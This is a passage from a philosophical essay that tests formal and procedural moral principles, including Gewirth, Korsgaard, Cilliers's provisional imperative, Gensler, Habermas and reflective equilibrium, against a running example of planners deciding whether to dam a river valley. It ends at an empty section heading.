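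Honest people can also test the wrong maxim, because a maxim is a simplified description of an act, just as the planners' table is a simplified description of a river. Planners who believe the valley is empty scrub will sincerely test "flood scrub to produce electricity" and find nothing wrong with it. Kant could say that they acted in good faith, and perhaps they did, but that doesn't answer the family's question of whether anyone ought to flood the graves.

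### A computer check of the universal law test

Singh wrote Kant's test into an existing logic of obligation and derived verdicts from it using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can help find them. In this system, a maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, and the practical reading of the test determines whether it passes. Singh first used a tool that searches for counterexamples to show that the test does not follow from the logic of obligation, so it had to be added as an axiom. The same tool then found a model in which all the axioms are true, which shows that they are consistent.

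The proof that lying is wrong needs more than the axiom. Singh defines a lie as a falsehood that someone knowingly tells for a goal that requires somebody to believe it. The proof also assumes a "convention of trust", under which nobody believes something that everyone falsely asserts. Singh calls this uncontroversial common sense, but it is close to the claim Sesardić disputes when he says some people would still be fooled. A joke can succeed without anyone believing it, so with the same assumptions Singh could prove that joking is permissible.

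Korsgaard argued that you may lie to a murderer who hides his intentions and asks where his victim is, because you would be lying to a liar. Singh proves that the lie is permissible, but notes that the proof does not use the common-sense assumptions because they are too weak to generate a prohibition. The proof therefore supports Korsgaard's explanation less than it first appears to.

Singh found that the axiom becomes inconsistent if it applies to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Singh says philosophers had not discussed this problem. To avoid it, Singh had to restrict the test to well-formed maxims.

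Anyone who accepts all of Singh's axioms, definitions and assumptions cannot consistently deny that lying is wrong. This result is useful, but it does not help Kant with the unmoved planner, who has not accepted the test. Kant needed to derive the test, which Singh's proof uses as a premise.

### Gewirth's argument from action

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do without any moral premise. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he begins with something that a person can hardly deny while she is acting, namely that she is doing it for some purpose. Each agent is supposed to be able to go through the argument for herself. In outline:

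1. I act freely for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So I have to regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I have to claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. So I have to accept that every agent has the same right.

Gewirth called the resulting principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect their own rights to freedom and well-being and those of the people their actions affect. This principle has real content. If the authority floods Marta's village or leaves the fishers with no way to feed themselves, it takes away things they need to pursue any purpose. The principle probably protects the burial ground less, because the family can still act without the burial ground, though they may be much unhappier, and the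 dead have no purposes left to pursue.

Most of the controversy is about how a claim about oneself becomes a claim about everyone. Marta needs her freedom, and so does the builders' agent who once threatened to burn her house down. All that follows from this is that each of them has to value his or her own. Let V(x, y) mean that x has to value y's freedom. The first of these statements does not entail the second:

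- ∀x V(x, x)
- ∀x ∀y V(x, y)

Gewirth saw this problem, and his answer depends on the word "right" in line 5. If Marta claims a right, she needs some ground for it. Gewirth thought the only ground she can consistently give is that she is an agent with purposes, rather than, say, that she is honest or was born in the valley, because she would need freedom just as much if neither were true. The builders' agent also has purposes, so she has to grant him the same right.

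This seems correct if Marta has to claim a right in the first place. Bernard Williams and other critics denied that she does. She can want the agent not to interfere, and fight him if he does, without thinking he has a duty to leave her alone. Similarly, a chess player has to oppose every attack on her king, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to stop attacking it. Gewirth would say that freedom matters far more to an agent than a king matters to a chess player. That gives Marta a stronger reason to resist, but it doesn't turn her resistance into a claim about what the agent ought to do. The argument therefore becomes doubtful as early as line 5, where it moves from what Marta needs to what other people have a duty to do.

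### What the computer check of Gewirth's argument added

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, reconstructed Gewirth's argument in Isabelle. They say they do not aim to defend Gewirth or compare him with his rivals. Because the argument is in the first person, they drew on the philosopher David Kaplan's logic for words such as "I" and "now". In this logic, a sentence such as "I am here now" can be true whenever anyone utters it without being true in every possible situation.

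They succeeded in proving that, from every agent's perspective, every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. A standard laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. Gewirth had claimed that the step from "I" to all agents is a matter of pure logic, and they were able to confirm this for Kaplan's kind of validity. But they had to supply several premises that Gewirth had left out or stated differently. In plain words, these are:

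- If an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not actually possible.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. (This amends Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can".)

The argument now depends mostly on the premise about goodness. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller explain it as an obligation from the agent's own perspective, but the "ought" in their formula does not specify whose perspective it is. Marta could agree that she has reason to protect her freedom and still deny that it simply ought to be the case that she is free. Only the second claim gives anyone else a duty. Their confirmation that the generalization is logically sound therefore does not settle the dispute, because a critic can accept it and still reject this premise.

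The premise about interference is false if taken literally. If a drought made it impossible for Marta to be well, the premise would imply that somebody was interfering with her. A more careful definition might fix this, but someone would then have to check that the proof is still valid.

They also used a program to find a model of their axioms, which shows that the premises are consistent. Had the premises been contradictory, any conclusion would have followed from them. But a program that checks a proof can establish only that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that the premises are true or that the symbols mean what Gewirth meant by "good" and "right". Anyone can make a bad argument valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". The formalization is still useful because it gives both sides a definite list of the argument's assumptions. Gewirth's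 critics have to reject at least one of them, and his defenders know exactly what they have to argue for.

### Korsgaard on what it takes to act

Korsgaard's own theory is the best-known example of constitutivism, the view that what we ought to do follows from what it is to be an agent. She compares actions with houses. A house has to provide shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house, and the builder cannot object that this standard does not apply to him. If acting also has standards of its own, everyone who acts is subject to them.

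Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) begins with the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they rely on what she calls practical identities, descriptions under which they value themselves. When Marta takes in her sick brother, for example, she does it as his sister. Marta could give up almost any one of her identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything. She needs some identity because she is human, and humans have to reflect before they can act. Korsgaard concludes that if Marta values anything at all, she has to value her own humanity.

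To extend this to other people, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so nobody can have an essentially private reason. On her view, if Marta's humanity gives her reasons, it also gives reasons to others, and theirs gives reasons to her. It is plausible that reasons are public in the sense that other people must be able to understand them, but Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that other people must also share them. Marta may understand why the builders' agent wants her land and still see nothing in his reasons that counts in favour of giving it to him. Gewirth's argument has a very similar gap.

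### Enoch's objection and the reply from inescapability

David Enoch raised a problem that would remain even if that gap were closed. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), he supposes that Korsgaard is right about what it takes to be an agent. A sceptic could then say that he is happy to be a "shmagent", someone who does nearly everything agents do but lacks the aims that Korsgaard says agents must have. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces around with no interest in checkmate isn't really playing chess, but that is a criticism of her only if she has some reason to play chess.

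Luca Ferrero answered in 2009 that agency differs from chess because nobody can stand outside agency and decide whether to become an agent. Anyone who asks "do I have a reason to be an agent?" is already deliberating, and only agents deliberate. Enoch replied in later work that something can be inescapable and still have no authority over us. Someone who could never stop playing chess could still ask whether she had any reason to win.

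Ferrero is right that the sceptic cannot ask his question from outside agency, but the inescapable part of agency seems to contain little. The agent who threatened Marta planned what to say, chose his moment and got the promise he wanted, so he was certainly acting. He could not have done this if all action required respect for other people, though he could if it required only that people take the means to their ends.

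Constitutivists usually say that this man did act, but defectively, just as a leaking house is still a house. Korsgaard thinks that a person who acts badly is not fully unified, and so is not fully the author of his actions. That may be true of some people, but this man seems to have been of one mind throughout. Even if he was not, he can ask why he should care about being unified.

### Street's case against content from agency alone

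Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, agrees with Korsgaard that a person's reasons depend on her own point of view as someone who values things, and that valuing has rules built into it. Suppose a woman says that she has decisive reason to cross a river, and knows that the bridge is the only way over, but sees no reason at all to use the bridge. Street would say that the woman does not really judge that she has decisive reason to cross, because making judgments about reasons requires recognizing that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the necessary means.

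But Street argues, in papers published between 2008 and 2012, that rules of this kind never determine what anyone should value. She holds that people get their values from evolution, their upbringing and chance events in their lives, and that their reasons follow from those values. This implies that a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to torture people, and has no conflicting values, makes no mistake about what he has reason to do. Street accepts this consequence, which many philosophers find intolerable. On her view, the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him because we value other things.

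Street also rejects Korsgaard's route to the value of humanity. Marta can ask whether to go on valuing her work as a fisher, and answer by considering the other things she cares about. But if she sets aside everything she values and asks whether to value anything, she has no standard left by which to answer. Street thinks this question has no answer and needs none. If so, Marta need not trace all her identities back to her humanity.

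Street has not proved that agency could never yield any moral content. We can describe a Caligula with consistent values, but those values may still contain a hidden contradiction, just as mathematicians once described a set that turned out to be impossible. Earlier attempts lend her position some support, since Gewirth and Korsgaard both seem to need a premise about other people that an agent can reject. Those who cannot accept her verdict on Caligula can return to self-evident principles, as Parfit did, but they then rely on intuition again.

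If she is right, what the family can say to the unmoved planner depends on what he already values. If he tends his own mother's grave, for example, they can argue that he values the kind of thing he is proposing to flood. If he cares about no grave, and this fits with everything else he values, they cannot show him that he has made a mistake and can only hope that the rest of the authority outvotes him.

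## Principles that prescribe no particular content

If reason alone can't tell the planners what to value, a principle might still guide how they choose and what they leave open. Cilliers and his colleagues proposed the provisional imperative for this purpose. Others have proposed a rule about the number of choices, a set of consistency requirements and a procedure for discussion. All are meant to prescribe no particular content, so no discovery about the river should refute them. But some give guidance only with the unstated assumption that certain people, choices or differences matter.

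### The provisional imperative

Cilliers was reluctant to publish the imperative, because he wanted it to be the core of a later book. Preiser recalls that he eventually agreed to put a section on it in the last chapter of the collection they edited, Cilliers and Preiser's *Complexity, Difference and Identity* (2010). He died the next year without having written the other book. The chapter gives the imperative in four forms, which in plainer words are:

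1. Justify what you do only in ways that allow people to revise the justification.
2. Make only choices that keep further choice possible.
3. Show a fundamental respect for difference, even though your actions will reduce it.
4. Act only in ways that let the parts of a system go on enabling and constraining one another, so that these interactions flourish.

Preiser and Cilliers modelled the imperative on Kant's. As they reconstruct his reasoning, a purely formal principle can amount to little more than "follow this rule" until Kant adds that the rule must hold for everyone. They think the result encourages a certain attitude and can be used to test people's principles, but does not supply those principles.

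Woermann and Cilliers's own imperative, in its 2012 version, is "When acting, always remain cognisant of other ways of acting." They base the imperative on the claim that nobody has complete knowledge of a complex system. If that is true, everyone has a reason to leave room for correction, whatever they value. Woermann and Cilliers describe the imperative as "substantively-empty", like Kant's, but add that people cannot use it to generate universal ethical principles.

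The 2012 version requires much less than the earlier four. A planner who knows he could spare the graves but floods them anyway has complied with it. The 2010 versions at least forbid some acts, such as destroying the survey records so that nobody can reopen the decision. This makes them more useful, but also more likely to contain a view about what is good.

### Whether the imperative undermines itself

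According to Preiser, all four forms are "self-undermining", because each one requires people to do something and to remember that doing it leaves something out. Woermann and Cilliers admit that an imperative open to change looks like an impossible position, and say this is largely the point. They argue that people can't do without imperatives, but that every imperative comes from one way of framing the world and excludes others.

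The first form is less paradoxical than they suggest. A club can have a rule that members may change any rule, including this one, by a two-thirds vote. Nobody finds the rule contradictory, although the members could use it to abolish voting. People can likewise hold the first form open to revision along with everything else. It then binds them only until they find a good reason to drop it. That is less than Kant wanted from an imperative, but it fits everything else Cilliers believed.

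The third form describes a practical difficulty and involves no contradiction either. A translator who meets a pun has to choose one of its meanings, but she can respect the other by explaining it in a footnote.

The second form has a more serious problem, because every choice closes off others. Damming the river rules out a free-flowing river, and waiting rules out a dam this year. Nobody can keep every option, so the rule can't require that. If it requires only that some choice remains, almost anything satisfies it, since an authority that floods the valley can still choose what colour to paint the turbine hall. To get useful advice from the rule, the planners have to decide which options are worth keeping, and that requires a view about what matters in the valley.

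### Four attitudes

Woermann and Cilliers say that four attitudes support the imperative: provisionality, transgressivity, irony and imagination. Woermann (2010) had described ethics in *A complex ethics* as critical, provisional, transgressive and imaginative, and irony was added later.

Provisionality means treating one's framework as unfinished. *Ethics for MOOCs*, a series of blog posts about behaviour in large online courses, quotes the 2012 paper's claim that "every context is open to further description". A planner with this attitude would set a date for reopening the study before the concrete is poured.

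*‘Virtues’ for a Complex World* (Woermann, 2013) briefly defines the other three principles. Transgressivity keeps people from simply reinforcing what is current. For the planners, it would mean extending their study past the dam wall, even though their brief stops there. Irony helps people recognize the limits of either/or thinking. Moral imagination helps them take a critical part in making meaning in contexts shaped by power and politics. A planner might use it to picture what the reservoir would be like for the family whose ancestors lie under it.

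The 2012 paper also uses irony in a more ordinary sense, to mean a mismatch between what people expect and what happens. *Ethics for MOOCs* (2015) connects this with Morin's "ecology of action", the idea that an act begins to escape its author's intentions as soon as it enters a network of other people's actions. For example, if a dam makes a flood plain look safe, people may build houses there, and the rare flood that the dam can't hold then does more damage than it would have before. A planner with a sense of irony might think to ask whether a dam would have this effect.

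These attitudes would probably make the planners better at noticing what they have left out, but they are less help in deciding what to do about it. An official who takes a bribe to ignore the burial laws also transgresses a boundary, and a torturer needs imagination to know what his victim fears most. Woermann would not count either as virtuous, but to exclude them she needs to say which boundaries people should cross and what they should use their imagination for.

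### Which differences deserve respect

Cilliers and Preiser call difference the most important resource of a complex system. An ecosystem with many species may recover from a drought that would ruin a plantation, and a committee with members from different backgrounds may notice more. But a resource is valuable for some purpose, which may be a bad one. A criminal gang also does better with a forger, a driver and a safe-breaker than with three drivers. If difference is only a resource, people should respect it to the extent they approve of what the system does.

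If difference deserves respect in itself, the third form of the imperative has moral content, and that content needs limits. South African governments defended apartheid as "separate development", which they said would let each people preserve its own culture. Cilliers detested apartheid and could answer that it kept people apart, whereas the fourth form requires interaction. But that answer also counts against a small forest people who want outsiders to leave them alone. The forest people chose their isolation and black South Africans did not, but drawing that distinction relies on the value of consent, which none of the four forms mentions.

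Preiser's own illustration also brings in a definite value. She suggests that the American political philosopher Nancy Fraser shows how to apply the imperative with her principle of "parity of participation". Under this principle, a claim of justice is morally justified only if it promotes people's chances to take part as peers. This would help the fishers, who could demand a real say in the decision. But a defender of a caste system could keep his justification open to revision all his life, and the imperative would still give him no reason to treat people as peers. Fraser's principle is plausible because it is egalitarian, and that commitment to equality doesn't come from the imperative.

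The Dutch philosopher Harry Kunneman made a similar complaint in a chapter of the 2010 collection. He credited Cilliers with being one of the few complexity theorists to take ethics seriously, but he found Cilliers's ethics too "lean". Kunneman asked why anyone should prefer it to an ethics of care, to Habermas's ethics of discussion or even to the code of Italian Mafia families, which they practise brutally and with great economic success. He thought the problem came from Cilliers's decision to base ethics on a general theory of complex systems.

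He was right about the source of the problem. A Mafia family is a complex system, so whatever is true of all complex systems is true of it. Its boss can regularly reconsider who his enemies are, avoid alliances he couldn't leave, and encourage his lieutenants to keep one another in check. The boss can then plausibly claim to satisfy the first, second and fourth forms. Only respect for difference counts against him, and only if it includes respect for the people he wants to kill.

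Kunneman proposed adding stories to Cilliers's ethics. He drew on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who thought that people understand who they are by telling the story of their lives. Stories would give Cilliers's ethics more content, and the family's account of its visits to the valley is more useful to the planners than the four forms. But Mafia families have stories too, so somebody still has to judge which stories to live by.

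Preiser reports that Cilliers took such criticism seriously and wanted to give his ethics more substance. She then added two more imperatives, one about self-criticism and one about disclosing new possibilities. Her rules for self-criticism include "Distrust most strongly that which you believe most deeply", which she adapted from a book on technology by Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz. This is good advice for someone who has never examined her convictions, but it is much too strong as a general rule, because people often believe most deeply what they have the best grounds for, such as that torture is wrong.

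### Counting choices

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), proposed a simpler rule: "Act always as to increase the number of choices." Preiser notes that it resembles the provisional imperative. She says he proposed it because he thought people with more alternatives may have more chance to act responsibly.

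The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because the number of choices depends on how people describe them. Suppose the dam's electricity would give the village ten new things to do, but the dam would end fishing. If fishing counts as one option, the village has a net gain of 9. But the fishers work 12 pools with 3 kinds of net, and if each of those 36 combinations counts as an option, the village has a net loss of 26. Someone who cares about fishing will naturally describe it in more detail, so her values can affect the total without her noticing.

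Economists have worked out what a person has to accept in order to rank sets of options purely by their number. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 1990 that the following assumptions commit her to it:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom of choice.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them offers more.

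The last assumption causes a problem when some options are nearly identical. If one villager can leave only by a blue bus and another only by boat, they have equal freedom by the first assumption. Now a red bus starts to run on the same route as the blue one, and both villagers can use it. By the last assumption they are still equal, although one has a bus and a boat, and the other has two buses that differ only in colour. Pattanaik and Xu saw this kind of difficulty themselves. To avoid it, we have to give more weight to options that differ in ways that matter, and we can't work out which differences matter by counting options.

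Von Foerster's rule also doesn't specify whose choices to increase. A can of petrol gives the builders' agent more choices, including the choice to burn down Marta's house. Adding up everyone's choices doesn't solve this, because one trivial new option for each person in a large town could then outweigh the choices of a few fishers.

Some people are even better off with fewer options. If the village had a law against selling land to the builders, Marta would be safer, because the agent would gain nothing by threatening someone who couldn't sell. Von Foerster could reply that the law protects her more important choices, such as whether to go on living there. That is sensible, but it means judging choices by their importance instead of counting them. If the rule is meant to let people act responsibly, as his reason suggests, then the good it serves is responsibility, and an extra bus hardly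 contributes to that.

### When it pays to keep an option open

"Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, gives a more exact account of why open options are valuable. Arrow and Fisher showed that if developers can't undo a project's changes to a natural area, and people may learn more about its effects later, the lost chance to use that knowledge should count against building now. This holds even if nobody dislikes risk.

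Suppose someone tells the planners that there may be graves in the valley. With new, simpler figures, building the dam scores +100 if there are no graves and −60 if there are, and not building it scores 0. The planners think the two cases are equally likely. A survey would take a year, and the delay would lower the score by 10 points whatever the planners then decided.

| | No graves (0.5) | Graves (0.5) | Expected score |
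|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Wait, learn the answer, then decide | 100 − 10 = 90 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 100 − 10 = 90 | −60 − 10 = −70 | 10 |

If the planners learn whether there are graves, they build only when there are none, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, twice the value of building now. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble a year later and have lost 10 points, so waiting is worth only 10. A planner who kept the option open merely because it was an option would wait in both cases, which would be a mistake in the second.

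Waiting can be better than building now even if the survey might not settle the question. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose the planners build if it doesn't. Waiting is then worth 50q + 20(1 − q) − 10 = 30q + 10, which exceeds 20 when q is greater than one third.

This calculation gives the second form of the imperative a clear rationale, but only with values that come from outside it. Suppose a planner gives the graves no weight. For him the dam scores +100 whatever the survey finds, so building now is worth 100 and waiting is worth 90. He can accept all of Arrow and Fisher's argument and still build now. The family can't use the value of information to persuade him, because no survey result would change his decision.

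Waiting can also close options, because a severe flood during the survey could kill people and so end all their choices. The planners can include that risk in the expected loss from delay, and if the loss rises above 30 points, they should build at once even if the survey is certain to succeed. In other cases people can learn only by acting. For example, an authority that wants to know how a river carries silt past a barrier may have to build a small, removable one.

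Possibilities the planners haven't thought of are harder to handle, because the planners couldn't have put the −60 in the table before anyone mentioned graves. The best argument for openness here is past experience. Planners who have often missed things have some reason to choose a scheme they can alter, even if they can't say what they will want to alter.

### Gensler's consistency rules

Harry Gensler, an American logician and philosopher, tried to find out how much of ethics is purely a matter of form. His *Formal Ethics* (1996) adds four axioms to ordinary logic. Informally, they are:

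- Practise what you preach.
- Make similar evaluations about similar cases.
- Be consistent.
- To achieve an end, take the necessary means.

Gensler did not think these made a complete moral theory. He regarded them as common ground among theories that disagree about nearly everything else, and he took care to state them so that they had no unwelcome content. Take the last one. The builders' agent wants Marta's house, and threatening her is the only way to get it. Let E stand for "he has this end", M for "he takes the necessary means" and O for "it ought to be the case that". Two readings of the axiom are possible:

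- E → O(M)
- O(¬(E ∧ ¬M))

The first reading absurdly implies that he ought to threaten her because he wants the house. The second only forbids wanting the house while refusing to threaten her, so he can comply by giving up on the house. Gensler stated his axioms in this "don't combine" form, so they require anyone who violates them to change something but don't specify what.

He derived a version of the golden rule from consistency. Suppose a planner floods another family's graves. If the planner practises what he preaches, he has to think that the act is all right. If he also treats similar cases alike, he has to think it would be all right for someone to flood the graves of the planner's family in exactly similar circumstances. If he means it, he has to consent to that. So he ought not to combine flooding the other family's graves with objecting to the same being done to his own family's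 graves in exactly similar circumstances.

This gives the family a useful argument against a hypocrite, but not against the planner who doesn't care about any graves, because he consents sincerely. Gensler's second axiom excludes principles that mention names, so it blocks the maxim about John Doe that passed Singh's version of Kant's test. But it allows principles about skin color, because "done by a person with dark skin" contains no name and formal ethics doesn't define which features are morally relevant. A racist who would accept the same treatment if his own skin were dark is therefore consistent. Few racists would really accept it, so the golden rule is still powerful in practice, but its power comes from what people already want for themselves.

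Of the principles considered here, Gensler's have the least hidden content. Even so, people with incomplete models have a reason to question the demand for consistency. Suppose a woman holds 20 independent moral principles and is 95 per cent sure of each. The probability that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so she should think that at least one is probably false. If she believes all 20 and also believes that at least one is false, her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems more reasonable than someone who thinks he has made no mistakes. She can avoid the inconsistency by stating her beliefs as degrees of confidence, but then she needs different rules from Gensler's for deciding what to do.

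### Habermas and the people affected

Habermas, whom Kunneman mentioned as a rival to Cilliers, thought that philosophers should describe a fair procedure and leave the content to the people who use it. Under his 1983 principle of discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as participants in a practical discussion. Anyone able to speak may take part, question any claim, and express their wishes and needs, and nobody may use force or pressure to stop them.

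He argued that people accept these rules whenever they argue seriously. An official who says "we convinced the whole village by locking up the people who disagreed" is misusing the word "convinced". This is a good point about arguing, but the authority doesn't have to argue with the fishers. Its officials could discuss the dam among themselves with perfect openness and then send in the bulldozers. To criticize them, we have to hold that they owe the fishers a justification. The American philosopher Seyla Benhabib, who defends a version of discourse ethics, accepts that it rests on a substantive commitment to respect everyone and treat them as equals.

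Woermann and colleagues list Habermas's ideal community of speakers among the approaches that remove complexity from what they study, although they also say that ethics is a matter of process as well as substance. The criticism is partly unfair, since participants in a discourse can reopen any norm when they have new reasons. Habermas's procedure is also more definite than the provisional imperative. An auditor could check whether the authority held a hearing in the fishing village and whether it threatened anyone who spoke there, but would find it very hard to check whether the planners had shown a fundamental respect for difference.

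If the authority may build only when everyone consents, one landowner can stop a dam that would save hundreds of people, and the people who would drown never consented to going without it. Habermas did not expect consensus on everything, and he allowed for fair compromise when interests conflict. But the participants then also need standards for deciding which terms are fair.

The authority also has to know whom to invite. Planners whose model stops at the dam wall won't think of the fishers downstream, so the procedure will have the same gaps as their model. A public notice along the whole river would help, because the fishers could then come without being invited. It wouldn't help people who are not yet born or the dead in the burial ground. The family can speak about the graves at the hearing, but the officials have to decide whether to treat them as people the flooding would upset or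 as representatives of the dead, who may have a claim of their own.

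## Moral principles held as revisable hypotheses

The officials at that hearing can't wait for philosophers to agree about the claims of the dead. They could adopt a provisional principle with definite content, such as "do not flood graves unless the family agrees", act on it this year, and change it if they find something wrong with it. This would give them more guidance than the provisional imperative, which only requires them to keep their choices open. Defenders of provisional principles have to explain what could show that such a principle is wrong, and why anyone should obey it in the meantime.

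### Descartes's temporary code

René Descartes needed a code of this kind because he had resolved to doubt everything he could and still had to live while he did so. In Part III of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he compares himself to a man who is rebuilding his house and needs somewhere else to stay during the work. His provisional morality has "three or four" maxims. In outline, the first three are:

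1. Obey the laws and customs of your country, keep its religion, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the most sensible people around you.
2. Be firm in action, and once you have adopted a doubtful opinion, follow it as steadily as if it were certain.
3. Try to master yourself rather than fortune, and change your desires rather than the order of the world.

He then reviewed the occupations open to him and decided to go on cultivating his reason. He preferred moderate opinions because they are easier to act on, and because someone who picks the wrong extreme ends up further from the right course. He illustrated the second maxim with the example of travellers lost in a forest. If they keep changing direction they may never get out, but if they walk straight ahead, even in a direction chosen by chance, they will at least arrive somewhere.

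The second maxim is good advice for anyone who has to act before she is certain. The other two are much less useful to the river authority. If it follows the first and copies what sensible authorities have done before, it will ignore the fishery. Under the third, the fishers should give up their desire for fish. Descartes also gave no way to test the code by living with it. He expected to replace it by reasoning, and he later described a perfect moral system as one that presupposes complete knowledge of the other sciences. Nobody has that knowledge, so anyone who follows his plan will live by the provisional code for life.

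### Dewey's tests

The American pragmatist John Dewey thought all moral principles are provisional, and that people improve them by acting on them. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) he compares a moral law to a law of physics. Each is a formula for how to respond under certain conditions, and people find out whether it is sound by using it.

On his account, people start to reflect when their habits no longer deal with a situation. They form a judgment about what to do, rehearse it in imagination, act on it, and compare the results with what they expected. The judgment is a prediction both of what will happen and of how people will value it once they have lived with it. Suppose the authority adopts the principle that it treats people fairly if it pays the market price for whatever the reservoir covers. The principle fails if the families can't buy similar land with the money, because the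 problem it was supposed to solve is still there. It also fails if they can buy the land but find, after some years, that no payment makes up for losing the graves.

For Dewey, people must both like a result and still value it when they understand what produced it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he uses Charles Lamb's comic story about villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down houses whenever they want pork. Enjoying the pork is fine, but it isn't worth destroying a house to get it.

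This gives experience a part in justifying principles, and it explains how people can discover that they were wrong about what is good. However, the test is only as reliable as the people who judge the results. The planner who doesn't care about graves will be satisfied with the new reservoir. Dewey would want the family's experience to count too, but the planner may disagree.

### Goodman and Rawls

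Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, described a way to revise rules without waiting for consequences. As Beisbart and Brun explain in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024), he asked how we can justify rules of inference. He answered that we amend a rule if it yields an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. John Rawls brought the method into ethics to justify his theory of justice, and called its goal "reflective equilibrium".

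Rawls started from considered judgments, which people make calmly, with the relevant information and with nothing to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes him as saying that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality", so reflective equilibrium involves more than checking general principles against particular cases. Rawls was most confident in judgments such as "slavery is unjust", but he treated every judgment as open to revision. In the "wide" version of the method, people also draw on background theories, such as theories of human psychology.

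In *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, Makin (2012) objects to philosophers treating intuitions as evidence when they test principles against them. If a woman claims that there is a raccoon in the house, we ask how she knows, and she shows us paw prints, which are evidence of the raccoon but not the reason it is there. If she claims that it would be wrong to tell Jones a certain story, we ask why, and she answers that it would hurt his feelings, which is what makes it wrong. Makin thinks evidence requires a causal path from the fact to the believer, and that moral facts have no such path. He concludes that people are generally right to reject a principle that conflicts with a verdict they hold strongly.

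The contrast between evidence and reasons is a good one, but evidence doesn't always need a causal path. Computers have confirmed that every even number from 4 to four billion billion is the sum of two primes. Many mathematicians take this as evidence that the rule holds for all larger even numbers too, although numbers don't cause anything. Moral intuitions are weaker evidence because nobody can check them by calculation, which is a reason to trust them less. Makin's conclusion would instead protect any verdict that people hold strongly enough, including many slave-owners' belief that slavery was acceptable.

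### A formal model

Critics have complained that reflective equilibrium is little more than a metaphor. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered by turning it into rules that a computer can follow. In their model, an agent has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. Both come from a fixed list of N sentences and their negations, with fixed logical relations between them. Three measures determine how good her position is:

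- Account: A = 1 − (p/N)². The penalty p is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which she has no view.
- Systematicity: S = 1 − ((k − 1)/m)², where k is the number of principles and m the number of sentences they imply, including themselves.
- Faithfulness: F = 1 − (d/N)², where d is the number of her initial commitments that she has dropped or now denies.

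The agent's total score, Z, is a weighted average, which in their worked examples is Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F. She keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the highest Z. She then keeps that theory fixed, chooses the commitments with the highest Z, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. She always reaches a stopping point because no step can lower the score and the number of possible positions is finite.

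Their examples use bare letters, but we can read one of them as a planner's views about the dam. She considers a consent principle, "take nothing that people live by or hold sacred unless they agree", and a welfare principle, "do whatever produces the most welfare". Suppose that these conflict and that, on the authority's figures, they have the following implications:

| Judgment | Consent principle | Welfare principle |
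|---|---|---|
| Ruining the fishery without the fishers' agreement is wrong | True | Open |
| Flooding the graves without the family's agreement is wrong | True | False |
| Burning the fishers' boats for fun is wrong | True | True |
| The authority may evict an unwilling household if that produces the most welfare | False | True |
| The authority should plant trees on its own land if that produces the most welfare | Open | True |

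The planner first accepts the welfare principle and the judgments about the fishery, the graves and the boats. These are inconsistent, because the welfare principle implies the authority may flood the graves. If she adopts the consent principle as her theory, p is 1 for contradicting the welfare principle and 0.3 each for the consent principle and for eviction. With seven sentences, A = 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.948 and Z = 0.982. The welfare principle would score only 0.940, so she chooses the consent principle. She then gives up the welfare principle and accepts everything her new theory implies, which raises Z to 0.998, and she stops.

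Now suppose nobody has thought of the graves, so the list has six sentences. She first adopts a theory combining the welfare principle and the fishery judgment, which scores 0.977, just above the consent principle at 0.975. Once she has accepted the theory's other implications, she can simplify it by removing the fishery judgment, and in the next step she drops that judgment from her commitments too. She ends with the welfare principle and no view about the fishery. Leaving out one case has therefore changed her basic principle and removed the fishers' protection. She can't detect this by checking her theory against her commitments, because the two fit perfectly.

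The margin is small, and with weights of 0.30 on account and 0.60 on systematicity she would have chosen the consent principle even without the graves. But the idea of reflective equilibrium does not determine the weights. Beisbart and colleagues apply this point to the old complaint that the method is too conservative, since giving faithfulness more weight makes it more conservative. They also ran the model from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95 per cent of these runs the agent reached the highest score available, and 75 per cent of those ended in a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies all her commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

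### Whether people would converge

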